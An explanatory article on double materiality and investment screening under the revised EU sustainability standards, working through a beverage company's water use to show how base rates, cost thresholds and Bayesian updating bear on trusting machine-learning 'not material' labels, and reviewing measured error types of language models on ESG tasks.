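# Human judgement and machine-learning screens in investment and materiality assessment

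## Materiality, investment screens and the tools used for them

Materiality assessment means deciding which sustainability topics, such as water use, carbon emissions and working conditions, matter enough for a company to report on them or for an investor to weigh them. In the related task of investment screening, an investor sorts a large number of companies to decide which to hold, avoid or examine more closely. Both tasks involve a lot of reading. *Double Materiality in Practice*, Nahrstedt's working paper on large listed EU companies, puts the average sustainability report for 2024 at 62,574 words, and an analyst may cover dozens of companies. Analysts and companies now hand part of this work to machine-learning tools. For each company or topic, these tools return a screening output, which can be a flag, a score, a ranking or a drafted judgement.

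An analyst at an asset manager who covers a beverage company might find that her screening tool labels water use "not material". From that label alone, she can conclude only that a procedure somebody set up, using documents or data somebody chose, placed water use below a cut-off. Whether water matters to the company's profits and whether the company's pumping harms people downstream are separate questions. To use the label to answer either one, she has to find out which sense of "material" the tool's makers had in mind and what information the tool used.

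She has some reason to be suspicious. Nahrstedt went through the reports of 241 companies by hand and found that 42.3% had judged water and marine resources material for 2024. In consumer staples, which includes drinks makers as well as food and household goods companies, the figure was 72.2%, or 13 of 18. With so few companies, a 95% interval by Nahrstedt's method runs from roughly 49% to 88%. These are also the companies' own judgements, and some may be wrong, so 72.2% is only a rough estimate of the base rate, the share of cases that are truly material before anyone consults a tool. Still, most of the sector reported the topic as material, which is enough to justify a second look at a "not material" result.

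### What "material" means

Materiality is the property of information or a topic that makes it important enough to disclose or to weigh in a decision. Important to whom, though? Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), information is material when leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence either of two groups. One is investors, lenders and other creditors deciding whether to provide resources to the company. The other is everyone else who uses the sustainability statement, such as trade unions, business partners and civil society organisations. (EFRAG is the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards.)

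A topic has financial materiality if it can affect the company's finances and so its investors' decisions. The European standard includes effects on performance, cash flows, access to finance and cost of capital over the short, medium or long term. A topic has impact materiality if it matters because of the company's actual or potential effects on people or the environment. In a double materiality assessment, a company decides which topics are material in at least one of these senses.

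An issue can be material in either sense without being material in the other. Suppose the beverage company runs ten bottling plants, one of them in a dry river basin. If that plant draws down the aquifer and the neighbours' wells fail, the company has had an impact, even if it never loses any money. If the regional authority later cuts the plant's permit, the impact becomes financially material too. A drought that the company did nothing to cause can also stop the bottling line, which is a financial risk but not an impact of the company.

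To decide whether an impact or a risk is big enough, companies usually score it on a handful of factors. The first European standards, adopted in 2023, gave the scheme that most assessments still follow:

| Factor | What it applies to | The question for the beverage company |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Impacts | How badly does the pumping hurt those who share the water? |
| Scope | Impacts | How many people, or how much of the basin, does it affect? |
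| Irremediability | Negative impacts | Could the aquifer recover, and how long would that take? |
| Likelihood | Potential impacts, and all risks and opportunities | How probable is the harm, or the loss of the permit? |
| Size of the financial effect | Risks and opportunities | What would losing the permit cost? |

Severity consists of scale, scope and irremediability. Likelihood is separate, but some people include it in severity. An online guide by Ciferi, for example, explains the first three criteria clearly but counts likelihood as a fourth. This is a mistake because likelihood does not apply to harm that has already happened, and including it makes a grave but improbable harm look mild. For potential harm to human rights, the 2023 standards gave severity precedence over likelihood.

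The method used to combine the scores can decide whether a topic counts as material. Suppose the dry-basin plant scores 5 out of 5 for scale, 2 for scope because few people live there, and 2 for irremediability. The average is 3, so with a cut-off of 3.5, water is "not material". Using the highest score instead gives 5, which makes water material. (The numbers are invented, but both methods are easy to build into a spreadsheet.) The financial assessment can give a different result again. A 5% yearly chance of losing a permit worth EUR 40 million is an expected loss of EUR 2 million a year, which a large drinks company could reasonably call small.

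According to EFRAG's text of the revised European rules, quantitative scoring is "not necessarily required", and a qualitative analysis may be enough for a reasonable conclusion. A company that can already tell that an impact is severe need not assess each characteristic of severity separately. The scores in a typical assessment tool are therefore a convenience rather than a legal requirement, and their precision comes from the tool's design.

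### The EU rules in October 2026

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 made the double materiality assessment compulsory for large EU companies, and the first wave of companies reported under it for 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called Omnibus I, has since narrowed the duty to report to companies with both a net turnover above EUR 450 million and more than 1,000 employees on average. Nahrstedt estimates that about 80% of the companies previously in scope have dropped out. Non-EU groups with more than EUR 450 million of turnover inside the EU can also fall under the rules, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, and first-wave companies now below the thresholds are exempt for 2025 and 2026.

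The European Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). The EU's Official Journal published them on 21 September, according to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026). XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* gives 10 November 2026 as the date of entry into force. Companies must apply the new text to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. For 2026 they can use the new standards, the old ones, or the old ones with some of the new reliefs. They must state which version they used, and anyone who compares two drinks companies' reports for 2026, by hand or with software, should look for that statement first.

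EFRAG's draft said that a company "is not required to" report information that is not material. The European Commission changed this to "shall not", with limited exceptions. Leaving out a material topic was always a reporting failure, whether the tool or the reviewer missed it. Now a company can also breach the standard if either one wrongly marks information as material and the company reports it as a result.

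The second change is an explicit "top-down" route. A company may look at its strategy, sector, geographies and value chain (roughly, its suppliers and customers) and conclude straight away that a topic is or is not material. It has to assess specific impacts, risks or opportunities only where the answer is not evident. This saves work and will do no harm for many topics, but water is a harder case. EFRAG lists the availability of water in areas with water stress among the factors that can make an environmental impact exist in one place and not in another, and the analysis of geography can go down to a single water basin or site. The Commission gave companies more discretion over when to go that deep. They may need to do so when local context could reasonably be expected to change the conclusion, as it could for the beverage company with one plant in a dry basin and nine elsewhere.

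Outside the EU, the International Sustainability Standards Board uses only the financial sense of materiality in its standards IFRS S1 and IFRS S2. Information is material if leaving it out could influence the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors. If a company emptied its neighbours' wells with no foreseeable effect on its own finances, the topic would be material under the EU rules but not under the IFRS standards.

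### What an investment screen does

So far the question has been what a company must report. The analyst works for an investor, and her tool may well be an investment screen, which has a different purpose. Screens come in a few common forms. An exclusion screen removes companies that fail a fixed test, for instance those that earn more than a set share of revenue from tobacco or thermal coal. A ranking puts companies in order, often within a sector, so that the investor can favour those near the top. A controversy alert flags a company when news reports, court filings or campaign groups connect it with some harm.

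None of these screens settles whether a topic is material for the company. The beverage company can pass every exclusion test and still be draining an aquifer. It can rank first on water in a sector where every company manages water badly. An absence of alerts may mean that nothing happened, or that no journalist covered the basin. A screen also has to treat thousands of companies alike for the comparison to be useful, whereas a company's own assessment is supposed to depend on its particular plants, suppliers and neighbours.

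The investor's own reporting is no guide either. In Nahrstedt's sample, none of the 25 financial companies judged water material for 2024, compared with 42.3% of all companies. Some of the 25 presumably hold shares in drinks companies or lend to them. The revised standards also let an asset manager that invests clients' money under a mandate, with a fiduciary duty to those clients, leave those investments out of its own sustainability statement. Water can therefore be material for a drinks company and for the people deciding whether to own it, but not appear in the asset manager's report.

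### Three kinds of tool

The meaning of "not material" can depend a good deal on the type of tool that produced the result. There are three broad types, and a commercial product may use more than one in sequence.

Text classifiers sort passages into categories, such as whether a paragraph from an annual report is about water. Mousavian Anaraki, Croce and Basili (2025), in *Large language models for sustainability reporting*, reviewed 21 papers from 2017 to 2024 and found models of this type well suited to matching report text with reporting frameworks and to detecting misleading claims. Researchers have used one such model, ClimateBERT, which is tuned for text about climate, to flag statements that may mislead. Classifiers are less suited to the analyst's purpose because they work only on what the company wrote. If the beverage company barely mentions water, a tool that counts water passages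 will find few, and a materiality label based on that count will reflect how little the company said about water rather than how much water matters to its business.

Generative language models, such as the GPT and LLaMA families, produce text. An analyst can use one to extract a figure from a report, such as cubic metres of water withdrawn, or to draft a judgement with reasons. Developers often add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a set of documents for relevant passages and then gives them to the model along with the question, so that it can base its answer on them. Mousavian Anaraki and colleagues are enthusiastic about language models in general, but they describe the gain as less manual effort in initial screening and say expert validation remains necessary. The models in the papers they review are at least two years old. Newer ones are much more capable,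 so the review is a better guide to the types of tool than to how well current versions perform.

Score-predicting models are the third kind. They use data about a company, such as its sector, size, countries of operation, emissions and past incidents, to estimate its sustainability rating or its chance of a controversy in the next year. A model trained on a rating agency's past scores estimates what that agency would probably give the company, even if the agency is wrong about water. Similarly, a model trained on companies' own materiality conclusions estimates what a company would probably conclude, whether or not that conclusion is right. Among the 202 companies that Nahrstedt could follow into a second year, the share that judged water material fell by 2 percentage points. The data don't show how much of this change came from companies learning to assess better, copying their peers or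 trimming their reports ahead of the new rules. A model fitted to either year would reproduce that mixture.

### One assessment, step by step

*Simplifying Double Materiality Assessment via IPA* (intelligent process automation), published by the accounting and consulting firm EY, briefly describes a language-model tool for double materiality assessments. Because EY is describing its own product and gives no accuracy figures, the document is mainly useful as evidence of how such a tool works.

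The team first lists every impact, risk and opportunity that it wants assessed, along with the factors for each. For the beverage company, one line might be "water withdrawal at bottling plants reduces supply to nearby users". If that line covers the whole group, the team is likely to give it a single answer, and the average would hide the impact of the plant in the dry basin. EY's examples of factors are severity, scope and likelihood, which is slightly odd, since scope is part of severity in the European scheme. A team that added up all three would count scope twice.

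Next, the team drafts the questions a human assessor would have in mind while reading the documents, such as how many people rely on the same source or whether the authorities have restricted pumping there. The team enters the questions in an Excel template, rewords them to suit a language model, and then selects the reports and other documents that the model will be able to search.

This last choice probably shapes the result more than any other. EY notes that retrieval reduces hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) and grounds the answers in the source content. This helps, but it can't supply facts that the documents leave out. If the team supplies only the company's annual report and sustainability policy, the model will have only the company's account. The sources that EFRAG suggests for a materiality assessment are broader and include scientific data, expert advice and engagement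 with affected stakeholders. The model can draw on a conversation with farmers near the plant only if someone has written it up and included it in the documents supplied.

The rest of the process is automatic. A Python script goes through the spreadsheet line by line, sends each question to the language model and writes the reply into the matching cell. The result is an Excel file that gives each impact, risk or opportunity a score for every factor, a rationale for the score and references to the relevant documents.

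EY says that the process needs human intervention "in certain steps" but doesn't say which. People clearly write the list and the questions and choose the sources. The description also omits how the scores become a label of "material" or "not material". Somebody has to set a cut-off, or read the rows and decide. If the analyst's tool works this way, the label she received is the least informative cell in the row. The references are more useful, because she can open those documents and see whether any of them covers the plant in the dry basin.

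## What makes a screening output an input or a verdict

Suppose the analyst opens the documents behind the "not material" label and finds that none of them covers the plant in the dry basin. The label is one piece of evidence among several if she can still mark water as material, or ask for the permit records before she decides. But her reading makes no difference if her firm has already loaded the label into its portfolio system and nobody will take it out.

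A firm uses a screening output as an input if other evidence available to the analyst could have changed the decision. Otherwise, the firm uses it as a verdict, even if a person formally signs it. This test applies to one decision at a time, so a firm can use the same tool as an input for one company and as a verdict for the next.

Applying the test means keeping the output fixed and imagining different evidence in the file, such as a court order that stops pumping at the dry-basin plant. The output was a verdict if the decision would have been the same because nobody would have seen the order, or because nobody who saw it could have acted on it. Counting how often the analyst agrees with the tool is a poor substitute, because an analyst who reads nothing will agree nearly all the time, as will one who has a good tool and reads every file carefully.

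European data protection law must make a similar distinction for decisions about people. In the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On the facts before the Court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score is already an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't have the details.

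The ruling protects natural persons, so it does not cover an investor that screens drinks companies. But the same gap can arise between an investor and its vendor. If the vendor says the client decides and the client says the model is confidential, nobody can explain why the screen left out water.

### Hard cases

Suppose a tool labels 200 company-topic pairs and the head of research signs the list without opening any of the files. All 200 outputs are verdicts. If she opens ten files and could change the result in each, those ten outputs are inputs and the other 190 are still verdicts. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar line in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should in every case have the authority to alter the decision,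 understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions unchecked.

People seem to misjudge whether a tool's output is an input to their decision or the decision itself. In *Key findings*, from a report on recruitment, the ICO warns that some employers may class a tool as decision support when it could be making the decisions. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, gives the example of a recruiter who merely "validates" an algorithm's ranking. A head of research who signs a list without opening it is doing much the same thing.

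If a fund automatically excludes every company with a high predicted risk of controversy but lets companies appeal, the output is a verdict until somebody appeals. The ICO's draft gives a similar example, in which a bank's system sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement, because a person has to be involved before the decision takes effect.

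An appeal can turn the output into an input, provided the person who hears it can reverse the exclusion and reads what the company sends. EU regulators asked for roughly this in their guidelines. As summarised in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything new. Appeals will mostly correct wrongful exclusions, though, because a company that the tool has wrongly cleared has no reason to complain, and the neighbours whose wells are failing have probably never heard of the fund.

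With a fixed rule, such as excluding any company that earns more than 5% of its revenue from tobacco, people made the decision when they wrote the rule. The ICO reasons the same way about a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. But if a language model extracted the revenue figure from an annual report and nobody checked it, the model's output still determines whether the rule applies.

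Some scores only set the reading order. An analyst has 200 companies ranked by predicted water risk and starts at the top. If she reads all 200 before deciding anything, the ranking does no harm. If the deadline arrives when she has read 60, the ranking has determined the outcome for the other 140. The ICO's *What is ADM?* counts a system that triages patients by predicted risk, with no meaningful human involvement, as automated decision-making. Patients can be harmed just by waiting, whereas for companies near the bottom of the analyst's list, the order matters only if she decides before she reaches them.

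If the tool doesn't flag water, the topic never reaches the analyst. This is the easiest verdict to overlook because nobody rejected the topic or signed anything. She may have read about the failing wells in a newspaper, but she had no decision to use that evidence in. The output is a verdict unless the topic can reach her another way, for instance if she goes through the full list herself and can add to it. This holds even though people built the tool and chose the cut-off. The ICO says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case.

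Using an output as a verdict can be reasonable. Two analysts with 1,000 company-topic pairs can't review them all, so they might read only the pairs the screen flags. The flags are then inputs to their judgement, but each "not material" result is a verdict because nobody reviews it. Whether this is safe depends on how often those results are wrong.

### How often the label is wrong

A tool that screens 1,000 company-topic pairs, 100 of them material, might catch 80% of the material pairs and correctly clear 90% of the rest. (These rates are invented, and an analyst would want measured ones for her own tool.) It would flag 80 material pairs and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so only 47% of its 170 flags would be right. Of the 830 pairs it didn't flag, 20 would be material, so a "not material" label would be wrong 2.4% of the time.

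Now keep the tool and change the base rate, so that 870 of the 1,000 pairs are material:

| | 100 material | 870 material |
|---|---|---|
| Material pairs flagged | 80 | 696 |
| False flags | 90 | 13 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 98% |
| Missed topics | 20 | 174 |
| Pairs correctly cleared | 810 | 117 |
| Share of "not material" labels that are wrong | 2.4% | 60% |

The tool catches 80% of material pairs in both columns, but how far the analyst can trust each label depends on how many pairs are material. With 100 material pairs, the analyst should doubt the flags but can mostly believe "not material". With 870, the flags are nearly always right, and "not material" is wrong more than half the time.

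The 20 missed topics are 2.4% of the 830 labels but a fifth of all the material topics. If nobody opens the unflagged files, all 20 will stay missed.

Overall accuracy hides most of this. The tool gets 89% of pairs right in the left-hand column, but labelling all 1,000 pairs "not material" would get 90% right. It gets 81% right in the right-hand column, where labelling every pair "material" would get 87% right. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate in the sample that produced it.

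### What the base rate might be

At least one vendor works with a figure like 870. Morningstar Sustainalytics, a sustainability ratings firm, sells investors a tool for double materiality assessments. Its employees Givaudan, Yay Celik and colleagues say in *Examining Double Materiality* (2026) that the tool rates 87% of combinations of subindustry and topic as material.

The 87% figure covers 1,350 combinations of 135 subindustries and the ten topics of the European standards, not individual companies. A subindustry counts the same whether it contains five companies or five hundred, and a topic can matter for drinks makers in general without mattering for every drinks maker. The figure is also a vendor's estimate, based on its own product and published in an article promoting that product. The article includes no check against companies' own assessments.

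The base rate also combines financial and impact materiality. According to Givaudan and colleagues, 42% of the combinations are material in both senses and another 45% in only one, but just 56.9% are financially material. The gap is wider for water, which has material impacts in roughly 90% of subindustries but is financially material in only 46.7%. An analyst therefore has to know which sense her tool uses before she can choose the right base rate for it.

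Companies report fewer material topics than the Sustainalytics tool does. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers 905 sustainability statements for the 2025 financial year and finds an average of 6.4 material topics out of ten. Climate change was material for 99% of companies, water for 35% and affected communities for 31%. For the previous year, EFRAG found that only 10% of 656 companies judged all ten topics material, whereas the Sustainalytics tool rates all ten as material for about a third of subindustries. Companies are probably leaving out some topics that matter, and Sustainalytics probably rates too many topics as material. Part of the gap also comes from comparing companies with subindustries.

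EFRAG's percentages themselves come from a machine-learning tool, a generative model that read the statements. Staff checked its answers by hand on a 5% sub-sample, about 45 statements, and accepted a question once the model made fewer than three major and five minor errors on it. If they refined the prompts on the same statements they used for checking, the error rate on the other 860 could be higher than on the sub-sample. The percentages are good enough for a rough base rate, and EFRAG calls the results indicative.

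The average across all companies can also be badly wrong for one sector. Nahrstedt found that only 2 of 22 communication services companies judged water material for 2024, against the 13 of 18 in consumer staples. Here is the same invented tool at each of these base rates:

| Source of the base rate | Share material | Flags that are right | "Not material" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
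| Nahrstedt, water in communication services | 9% | 44% | 2% |
| EFRAG, water in all sectors | 35% | 81% | 11% |
| EFRAG, average over ten topics | 64% | 93% | 28% |
| Nahrstedt, water in consumer staples | 72% | 95% | 37% |
| Givaudan and colleagues, all combinations | 87% | 98% | 60% |

So an analyst who gets "not material" for water at a telecoms company can reasonably move on. The same label from the same tool would be wrong more than a third of the time for the beverage company. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, since the sector samples are tiny and a real tool's error rates will differ between sectors, but the difference between 2% and 37% is too big to ignore.

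### How sure is sure enough

Is a 37% chance of being wrong too high? That depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that water is material. If the analyst treats water as material, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false flag). If she leaves it out, her expected cost is p × C(missed topic). Treating it as material is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C(false flag) < p × C(missed topic),

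which rearranges to

p > C(false flag) / [C(false flag) + C(missed topic)].

If missing a material topic is nine times as bad as flagging an immaterial one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The analyst should treat water as material whenever the probability that it is material is above 10%, even if it probably isn't.

With 100 material pairs in 1,000, the tool does well by this standard. A "not material" label lowers the probability that a pair is material to 2.4%, below the threshold, and a flag raises it to 47%, well above. If a false flag counts as 1 and a missed topic as 9, following the tool gives a weighted error total of 90 + (20 × 9) = 270. Marking everything material gives 900, and so does marking nothing.

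With 870 material pairs, the probability that a pair is material is above 10% whichever label the tool gives it, so treating every pair as material and ignoring the tool minimises the loss. That loss is 130 units, one for each pair that isn't material. Treating the tool's labels as verdicts would produce a loss of 13 + (174 × 9) = 1,579 units, about twelve times as much.

The ratio of nine is only an illustration, and someone has to choose the actual ratio. If missing a topic is only three times as bad as a false flag, the threshold rises to 25%. The revised European standards probably raise the threshold slightly for companies, because reporting immaterial information can now breach them. The threshold should be much lower for an investor deciding whether to spend an hour on a file, because a false flag wastes only that hour. The two errors can also affect different people, since the company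 pays for an unnecessary water disclosure while its neighbours may suffer from a missed impact.

### Combining the output with other evidence

When the analyst has other evidence, she can combine it with the output by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds are the probability that the topic is material divided by the probability that it isn't. For water in consumer staples, 13 companies to 5 gives odds of 2.6. The rule is

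new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence turns up when the topic is material, divided by how often it turns up when the topic isn't. The tool in the example gives "not material" for 20% of material pairs and 90% of the others, so the ratio for that label is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. For a flag it is 0.80 / 0.10, or 8.

For the beverage company, a "not material" label lowers the odds that water is material from 2.6 to about 0.58, a probability of 37%. That is too high to drop water under a 10% threshold. This tool's "not material" label can bring the probability below 10% only if the base rate is below one third, and EFRAG's 35% for water across all sectors is slightly above that.

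Now suppose an independent survey finds plenty of groundwater at all ten plants, and that this finding is six times as common where water is not material. The odds fall to about 0.10 and the probability to 9%, so she can leave water out. Without the label, the survey would have left the probability at 30%, so she needed both. If the survey had instead found a shrinking aquifer, and that finding were six times as common where water is material, the probability would have risen to 78%. Her decision depends on the survey as well as the label, so she is using the label as an input.

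This multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent of the output, meaning that an error by the tool doesn't make the same error in the new evidence more likely. The company's annual report usually isn't independent if the tool has already read it. Suppose the report barely mentions water, the tool returns "not material", and the analyst reads the report and reaches the same conclusion. If she takes this as agreement between two separate tests with the same error rates, she multiplies by 0.22 again and gets 11%, close to the threshold.

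But the report's omission misled both her and the tool. Suppose, again with invented rates, that when the tool has missed a material topic, she misses it too 90% of the time because the report doesn't contain the information, and that when the tool has correctly cleared a topic, she agrees 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for her agreement is then 0.90 / 0.95, which is nearly 1, so the probability falls from 37% to about 35%, not to 11% as she thought. Reading the report can still reveal that the tool misread a table or skipped a page. If she disagrees with the label, the same rates raise the probability to 54%, so her disagreement is much more informative than her agreement.

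This shared blind spot is likely to be common for water. EFRAG found that, among companies that reported the non-climate environmental topics as material, 77% gave their figures only for the whole company and virtually none broke water figures down by river basin. An analyst can reread such a report without learning that one plant sits in a dry basin. The analyst would learn more from the permit register, a hydrological map or a call to the farmers' association.

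Other evidence can overlap with the output in less obvious ways. Two vendors' tools may both have been trained on the same company reports, so their agreement may be little more informative than one label. The base rate can also overlap with the output. If a model already uses the company's sector to make its prediction, an analyst who starts from the sector's base rate and then applies the tool's general error rates counts the sector twice. To avoid this, she would need error rates measured within consumer staples. A tool such as Sustainalytics' gives one answer per subindustry and topic, so every soft-drinks company in the same subindustry gets the same answer on water, whether or not it has a plant in a dry basin. The analyst does better to treat that answer as a rough base rate and then add evidence about the company itself.

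## How the tools go wrong

The error rates in the examples so far are made up. The studies below measured real error rates for some of the steps inside a screening tool, such as scoring a company's disclosure or answering questions about a report. They tested language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. None of them measured how often a tool wrongly calls a topic "material" or "not material" for a company, so the analyst can use them to learn which mistakes to look for, but not to estimate her own tool's error rate.

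### Misread and invented facts

*The AI Annotator* (2025) tested language models on a task fairly close to an analyst's ordinary work. The task was to score the sustainability reports of 18 football clubs from Europe's five biggest leagues on 11 topics, such as clean energy, water efficiency and waste. Three researchers scored each report and then agreed on a single score of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 for each topic. Each model received the same scoring rules and rated every report five times.

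GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2024, gave the agreed score about 56% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 did so 39% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 2 did so 34% of the time. Picking one of the five scores at random would match 20% of the time. On a scale that ends at 3, GPT-4o's average error was 0.60 points over all its scores, including the correct ones, and about 1.4 points over the wrong ones.

Some of these errors were hallucinations, which the researchers defined as either made-up facts or scores that ignored the rules. The rate was 16% for GPT-4o and Llama 3, mostly from ignoring the rules, and 33% for Qwen 2, which often made up information that wasn't in the report. When GPT-4o checked its own answers, its rate fell to 10%, but its exact matches rose only from 56% to 58%, so most of the mismatches presumably had some other cause. A few may be fair differences of judgement, since human raters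 also disagree with each other.

The models also stated how confident they were in each score. GPT-4o matched the researchers 68% of the time when its confidence was high and 39% when it was low, so its stated confidence was worth something. Llama 3 and Qwen 2 did worst when they were most confident. (The exact figures are shaky. Qwen 2 supposedly scored at least 36% at every level of confidence but 34% overall.)

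Looking up live data adds more ways to get a fact wrong. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from the Spanish securities regulator CNMV, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score Spanish shares and sorted the failures into 22 types. One answer about the travel technology company Amadeus IT Group used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, an unrelated company. Another relied on a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the data. A third miscalculated a weighted score as 0.71 instead of 0.56. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report no error rates because the rates depend so much on the model and the prompt.

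The models seem to be worse at predicting figures than at identifying categories. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) tested them on 190 company reports, most of them German or Austrian, using the EU Taxonomy, the EU's classification of sustainable economic activities. The models failed to predict the required figures when the prompt included no worked examples, but showed "moderate promise" at identifying a company's activities.

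Newer models do better on some tasks, but by less than one might expect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, put 246 sustainability questions to 20 language models. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) GPT-4o got 73% right, GPT-5.4 76%, Claude Opus 4.6 77% and Gemini 3 Flash 81%. GPT-5.2, though much newer than GPT-4o, got one fewer question right. The highest score, 84%, went to the team's own system, ESGAgent, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash and adds document search, web research and a planning step. It beat Gemini 3 Flash alone by eight questions, so some of its lead could be luck.

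Zhao and colleagues chose questions with exactly one correct answer. Whether water is material for a particular drinks company is rarely that clear, so the 56% and 84% figures are not accuracy rates for materiality labels.

### Missing context

A model can process every sentence correctly and still give a wrong answer if the text it receives lacks the information it needs. In the football study, the software that turned the PDFs into text left out the tables and figures. The human raters apparently worked from the full reports, so GPT-4o may have lost points over data it never received. The same could easily happen with the beverage company, which will almost certainly report its water withdrawals by plant in a table, if it publishes them at all.

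A model given the right document may still not use all of it. When Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk uploaded companies' regulatory filings, DeepSeek often failed to process the longer ones and returned oversimplified summaries. Its stock picks got worse with the extra documents, although newer versions partly fixed the problem. In another case, a model used only a small part of an attachment for one query and the whole document for an equivalent one. The models didn't always disclose that they had skipped something, and it can be impossible to tell from an answer how much of the document the model used.

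Questions that require several pieces of evidence are harder still. Zhao and colleagues used 132 questions from practice material for an investment certificate, which took one or two steps to answer, and 114 others that took three to five steps, often with attachments such as PDFs, spreadsheets or recordings. GPT-5.4 got 86% of the shorter questions right and 65% of the longer ones. ESGAgent got 90% and 77%, but without its web research tool its score on the longer questions was 66%. Deciding whether water is material at the dry-basin plant also takes several pieces of evidence, because someone has to connect a list of sites, a map of water stress and a local permit.

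The references a tool supplies can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues had ESGAgent and four commercial research tools write reports, then checked whether each cited source supported the sentence that cited it. The check failed for 7% of ESGAgent's citations, 11% of OpenAI's, about 20% of Google's and of xAI's, and 27% of Perplexity's. These figures are rough, because the checking was automatic and they aren't entirely consistent with the paper's own definitions. Still, an analyst who sees a reference to a water survey next to "not material" should open the survey before counting it as evidence.

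### Outdated information

Old data is hard to spot because every number may have been correct once. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that a model had combined a company's 2025 earnings per share with its 2024 share price. Other answers repeated a final score from an earlier response even though the answer's new calculation gave a different number.

They didn't count these mistakes, but they ran a related test. For each company, they added the previous month's filings and averaged the score based on those filings with the original score. With a simple prompt, the share of stocks that the models correctly placed above or below the market rose from 55.4% to 57.9%. The gain may come from the fresher documents or from the averaging, which tends to reduce the effect of mistakes in either score.

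In a materiality assessment, the most recent annual report can be over a year old by the time the next one appears, and the regional authority could have cut the plant's permit in the meantime. The rules also change. If a model's training ended before July 2026, its training data doesn't include the final text of the revised European standards. Unless the tool supplies that text, the model might still treat reporting an immaterial topic as optional.

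### What companies don't disclose

LMU Munich's announcement *Sustainability reports* (2026) describes the largest study of this problem, published in *Nature Communications* by Kerstin Forster and colleagues at LMU and the University of Cologne. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, to search the reports of Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 501 sustainability indicators. They extracted 2.9 million data points from about 9,000 documents, which covered 2014 to 2023 and totalled 1.7 million pages. The announcement gives no error rate for the extraction, so anyone who uses the public dataset to judge a single company should check its values against the original PDFs.

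The number of indicators companies disclosed rose by an average of 52.4% over the period. Direct emissions fell considerably, but reported indirect emissions from the value chain grew more than fivefold. Victor Wagner, one of the researchers, attributed the increase in indirect emissions mainly to many companies counting more categories of them, and not necessarily to companies emitting more.

A screen that ranks companies by the change in their reported emissions would therefore penalise some of them for disclosing more. Suppose the beverage company reports the emissions from its glass suppliers for the first time. Its total rises, and it falls below a competitor in the ranking that still leaves its suppliers out. The comparison would be wrong even if Llama extracted both totals perfectly.

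The relationship between disclosure and performance also shifted over the decade. In 2014, companies with low ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth of companies, but in 2023 they disclosed only 6.8% fewer. A model trained on the early years to predict scores could have learned to associate sparse disclosure with low ratings, a pattern that would be much less useful now.

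A missing indicator is harder to interpret than a reported number. The researchers applied the detailed European disclosure requirements to reports from before those requirements took effect, so companies that left out an indicator were usually not breaking any rule. Under the current rules, a company may leave out water because it assessed the topic properly and found it immaterial, or because nobody asked about the plant in the dry basin. The report omits water in both cases, so a tool that reads it more accurately still can't tell them apart. Some companies publish no report at all. The football study covered 18 clubs because the researchers could find no sustainability reports from the others in the five leagues.

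### A systematic tilt

The mistakes so far can go in either direction, so some will cancel out across a large portfolio, but a tilt won't because it pushes most of the ratings the same way. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, looked for a tilt by giving language models two surveys that people had already answered, one of equity portfolio managers by Edmans, Gosling and Jenter and one of American retail investors by Giglio and colleagues. They prompted each model to answer as a portfolio manager or a retail investor during the period of the original survey. Each model answered every question 100 times, with settings adjusted to keep randomness low.

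One question asked how financially material eight environmental and social topics were, from 0 for immaterial to 4 for highly material. The managers averaged 2.29 and the models 2.84. The gap was widest for greenhouse gas emissions and ecological impacts, which include water use, and it almost disappeared for the treatment of suppliers. Here are four of the eight topics, with the ratings of three of the more recent models:

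| Topic | Managers | Average of models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 2.50 | 3.41 | 2.78 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Ecological impacts, including water use | 2.23 | 3.16 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 3.38 |
| Treatment of suppliers | 2.31 | 2.36 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Demographic diversity | 1.68 | 1.95 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
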